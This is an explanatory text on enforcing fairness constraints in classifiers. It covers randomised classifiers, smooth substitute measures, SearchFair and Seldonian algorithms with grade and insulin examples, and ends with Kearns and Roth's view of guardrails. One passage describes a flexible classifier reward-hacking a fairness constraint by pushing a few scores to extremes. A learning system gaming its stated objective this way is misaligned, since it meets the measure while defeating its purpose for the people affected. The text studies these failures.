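The solution to an objective with a fairness constraint may be a *randomised classifier*, which picks one of several trained classifiers at random for each decision. Suppose one classifier selects 8 percentage points too many people from group A, another selects 2 points too many from group B, and none lies between them. Using the first for 20% of decisions and the second for 80% closes the gap on average. Agarwal and colleagues allow such mixtures because they can offer better combinations of accuracy and fairness than any single classifier.

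However, two identical applicants can get different decisions by chance, which is hard to explain to the one rejected. *FIFA* (2022), a paper on fairness with unbalanced data, also points out that the randomised version has to store all the classifiers from training, which is less feasible for large models. The alternative, a *grid search*, tries many fixed combinations of weights and keeps the single classifier with the best trade-off. This works with two groups. With four groups, statistical parity requires a search in three dimensions, and a rule that equalises error rates among both qualified and unqualified people requires six. Trying ten values per dimension would mean training 1,000 classifiers for parity and a million for the error rates.

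Agarwal and colleagues proved that the randomised classifier comes close to the most accurate one that obeys the limits. How closely it obeys them for people outside the training data depends on the size of each group in that data. For most kinds of classifier, the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is about ten times as large for a group of 100 people as for a group of 10,000. The guarantee is no use if the designer asks for fairness measures that contradict each other. The method also can't enforce calibration.

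The researchers tested the algorithm on four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people each, covering incomes, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations. It generally matched or beat earlier methods. Most of the methods could reduce the gaps substantially with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on the Dutch census data used for occupations. Adjusting the decisions of a finished classifier removed the gaps most reliably, but sometimes caused more errors and always required knowing people's groups at the time of the decision.

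### When a smooth substitute hides the gap

Many training methods improve a classifier through small changes, guided by how each change affects the objective. A classifier gives each person a number and selects everyone above zero, so a small change affects the selection rate only if it moves someone's number across zero. Most small changes don't, so the selection rate provides little guidance for training. Researchers therefore often replace it with a measure that changes smoothly, such as the average of the numbers.

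Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that a classifier can satisfy such a substitute perfectly and still be very unfair by the original measure. Suppose each group has five members with these scores:

| | Scores in group A | Scores in group B | Difference in average score | Selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 1, 1, 1, 1, −4 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 4 | 0 | 80% and 20% |
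| Same classifier, 2 added to every score | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 0 | 80% and 100% |

Both classifiers satisfy the substitute because the groups have equal average scores, but the original classifier selects four times as many people from A as from B. Adding 2 to every score changes who gets selected, and even which group does better, without affecting the substitute. Lohaus and colleagues proved that adding a constant to every score never affects the two popular substitutes of this kind.

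The people with scores of −4 and 4 also show why the problem gets worse with complex models. A flexible classifier can reward-hack the fairness constraint by pushing a few people's scores to extremes, which balances the averages but leaves nearly everyone's decision unchanged. In a test on income data, tightening the limit on the substitute made simple classifiers fairer but had no effect on complex ones.

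More elaborate substitutes had other faults. One method limits the gap between two selection rates with smooth upper and lower bounds. On a small artificial dataset, no classifier could satisfy both bounds unless the designer allowed a gap of more than 1.13, even though the actual gap can never exceed 1.

Lohaus and colleagues' method, SearchFair, uses a smooth substitute for the fairness gap as a penalty but chooses the penalty's weight by measuring the real gap. It starts with one weight that favors group A and another that favors group B. It then tries the weight halfway between them, keeps the half of the range whose endpoints favor different groups, and repeats. After ten rounds, the range is about a thousandth of its original width. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, the gap changes smoothly with the weight, so some weight in the range must bring it to zero.

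In tests on six datasets, SearchFair found the fairest classifiers, and only one other training method matched it. The added fairness sometimes reduced accuracy slightly. On the income data, however, every method that achieved parity produced a classifier that gave almost everyone the same answer. SearchFair had removed the error introduced by the substitute, but a degenerate classifier like this still satisfies statistical parity.

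### Seldonian algorithms

A classifier can also meet a fairness limit on the training data by luck, then violate it on new people. Thomas and colleagues designed a family of algorithms to control this risk. They called the algorithms *Seldonian* after Hari Seldon, an Isaac Asimov character who makes probabilistic predictions.

The user supplies a measure of unwanted behaviour, $g$, which is positive when there is too much of it, and a tolerated probability of failure, $\delta$. The algorithm $a$ receives the data $D$ and returns a solution $a(D)$. Its designer must ensure that

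$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The probability refers to the sampling of the data. If someone repeated the whole process with $\delta = 0.05$ on many fresh datasets, no more than about 5% of the runs should return an unacceptable solution. The 5% does not mean that a solution may treat 5% of people unfairly.

The algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses one part to choose a single candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass a safety test, then runs the test on the other part. If the test gives enough confidence that the candidate is acceptable, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

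The test has to allow for chance. Suppose a clinic wants a program to miss no more than 10% of tumours, and a candidate misses 6% of the $n$ tumours in the held-out data. One standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, says with 95% confidence that the true rate is below

$$0.06 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

With 500 tumours, the bound is about 11.5%, so the candidate fails. With 5,000 it is about 7.7%, and the same candidate passes.

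Testing one candidate after another on the same held-out data would undermine the guarantee. If 20 unacceptable candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%. The algorithm therefore selects only one candidate to test.

### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on records of 43,303 students in Brazil. They used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university. Linear regression, a neural network and a method that combines many decision trees all overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. A university that used these predictions to choose students would have favoured men over women who would earn the same grades.

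The researchers defined unwanted behaviour as a difference of more than 0.05 between the average errors for men and women, and allowed a 5% chance of this behaviour. Two versions of the Seldonian algorithm kept the difference within 0.05.

In a second experiment, the researchers used algorithms to predict whether a student's grade average would be above 3.0. They ran 250 trials for each of five fairness measures, including statistical parity and equal opportunity, with different amounts of training data. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five measures, while FairLearn and another fairness method each violated at least one.

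This comparison favours algorithms that can return no solution, because returning none could not count as unfair. FairLearn always returned a classifier, even with very little data. But the Seldonian algorithms did begin returning solutions once they had a reasonable amount of data, without a significant loss of accuracy.

### Adjusting insulin doses

The team also built a Seldonian reinforcement learner for type 1 diabetes. People with this condition use a formula to decide how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too little leaves blood sugar high, while too much can make it dangerously low. The learner searched for a better formula using records of simulated days under an existing one. It could change the formula only if the records gave enough confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common.

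Thomas and colleagues compared the Seldonian learner with a standard one over 200 trials. The standard learner used the same records to estimate how well each possible formula would perform, then chose the one with the highest estimate. Its reward penalized low blood sugar, especially at dangerous levels, but the learner still often chose formulas that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian learner never did, and it could improve on the existing formula after one to five months of data.

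The standard learner's failure was partly statistical. When a learner compares many formulas using limited data, some look safer than they are, and the learner tends to pick these because it chooses the formula with the highest estimate. A larger penalty does not solve this, because the learner calculates the penalty from the same misleading data. In the hiring simulation, too, even heavily penalised regression sometimes returned predictors with a large gap between the groups when the datasets were small.

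All of this took place in a simulator, and Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors* reports that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people. The constraint was also relative to the existing formula, so if that formula often caused low blood sugar, the learner could cause it just as often.

### What the guarantee depends on

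The most cautious Seldonian algorithms need a lot of data. In the hiring simulation, a version that used Hoeffding's inequality never exceeded the limit, but it needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more than half the time. A version that used Student's t-test, which relies on stronger assumptions, needed about 10,000 and still exceeded the limit less than 5% of the time. Thomas and colleagues call this version *quasi-Seldonian*, because its guarantee is only approximate when those assumptions are false. Most employers have far fewer than 10,000 past applicants with known results.

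"No solution found" can mean that there are too few data or that the request is impossible. In the hiring simulation, no linear predictor could give both groups nearly the same average prediction and nearly the same average error, because the groups' real abilities differed. More data would not have helped a user who asked for both. Because the message doesn't distinguish these cases, the user may waste time collecting data or loosen the limit until a solution passes. Returning no solution is also safest when there is an acceptable default, such as the insulin formula a patient already uses. A new lender has no such default and still has to decide about its applicants.

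The guarantee covers only people who resemble those in the data. If a university changes its entrance exam or starts to attract different students, a predictor that passed the test may become unfair. The held-out data won't show this, because they come from the old population. The university would have to test the predictor again with new students, after its predictions had affected some of them.

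A badly chosen measure is a more basic problem. Suppose a predictor overestimates the grades of half the women by a full point and underestimates the grades of the other half by the same amount. The women's average error is zero, so the predictor could pass the grade test if the men's average error was also close to zero. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address harmful behaviour that the user never considered. The framework gives the user confidence that a solution meets the written constraint, which is still a proxy for fairness.

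### Telling the algorithm what else matters

Kearns and his colleague Aaron Roth, who wrote *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), argue for explicit constraints because learning algorithms optimise exactly the objective they are given. In Carnegie Council's *Designing an Ethical Algorithm, with Michael Kearns* (2019), an interview about the book, Kearns uses the example of a lending model, whose objective is almost always predictive accuracy. If discriminating would make the model 1% more accurate, training will produce a model that discriminates, "because you didn't tell it otherwise", even if no programmer wrote a racist rule.

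The same reasoning explains why a robot scored only on wheel speed and distance from walls might spin in place. Kearns and Roth conclude that designers should put values such as fairness directly into the code, alongside better laws and regulation. The designer first has to define those values precisely, including how to measure unfairness and how much of it to allow. Kearns told the Carnegie Council that this is in some ways the hard part, and that changing the algorithm to enforce a chosen definition is often fairly simple. The failures of smooth substitutes suggest that enforcement can be harder than he describes.

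The designer must also accept some loss of accuracy. As Kearns explained in his 2019 talk, if the most accurate lending model is discriminatory, removing the discrimination must make it less accurate. This is true by definition for accuracy on the data and labels that the lender uses. But a loss of accuracy does not always make anyone better off. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveling down in computer vision* that levelling down did most harm to the groups that image classifiers had previously served best.

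Adding a constraint also assumes that the main objective is sound apart from what it omits. For the medical software that predicted spending instead of need, requiring equal accuracy across groups would have changed little. A helpful constraint would have had to refer to patients' health, and a designer with data on health could also have changed the label.

The approach is harder to apply to models that generate text. In Penn Engineering's 2024 interview, Roth said that computer scientists often no longer have a well-specified definition of good performance for these models. ChatGPT learned to predict the next word, but people want to use it for many other things. Developers were relying partly on separate "guardrail" models that monitor conversations and intervene when they detect toxic language. Kearns considered this a step backwards from building the limit into the model. The right limit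 also depends on the use. Kearns would tolerate no toxic language in a tool that writes bedtime stories for children, but would probably accept much more in one that helps people write literary fiction. He and Roth therefore recommend dividing such tools into specific uses before deciding what to constrain.
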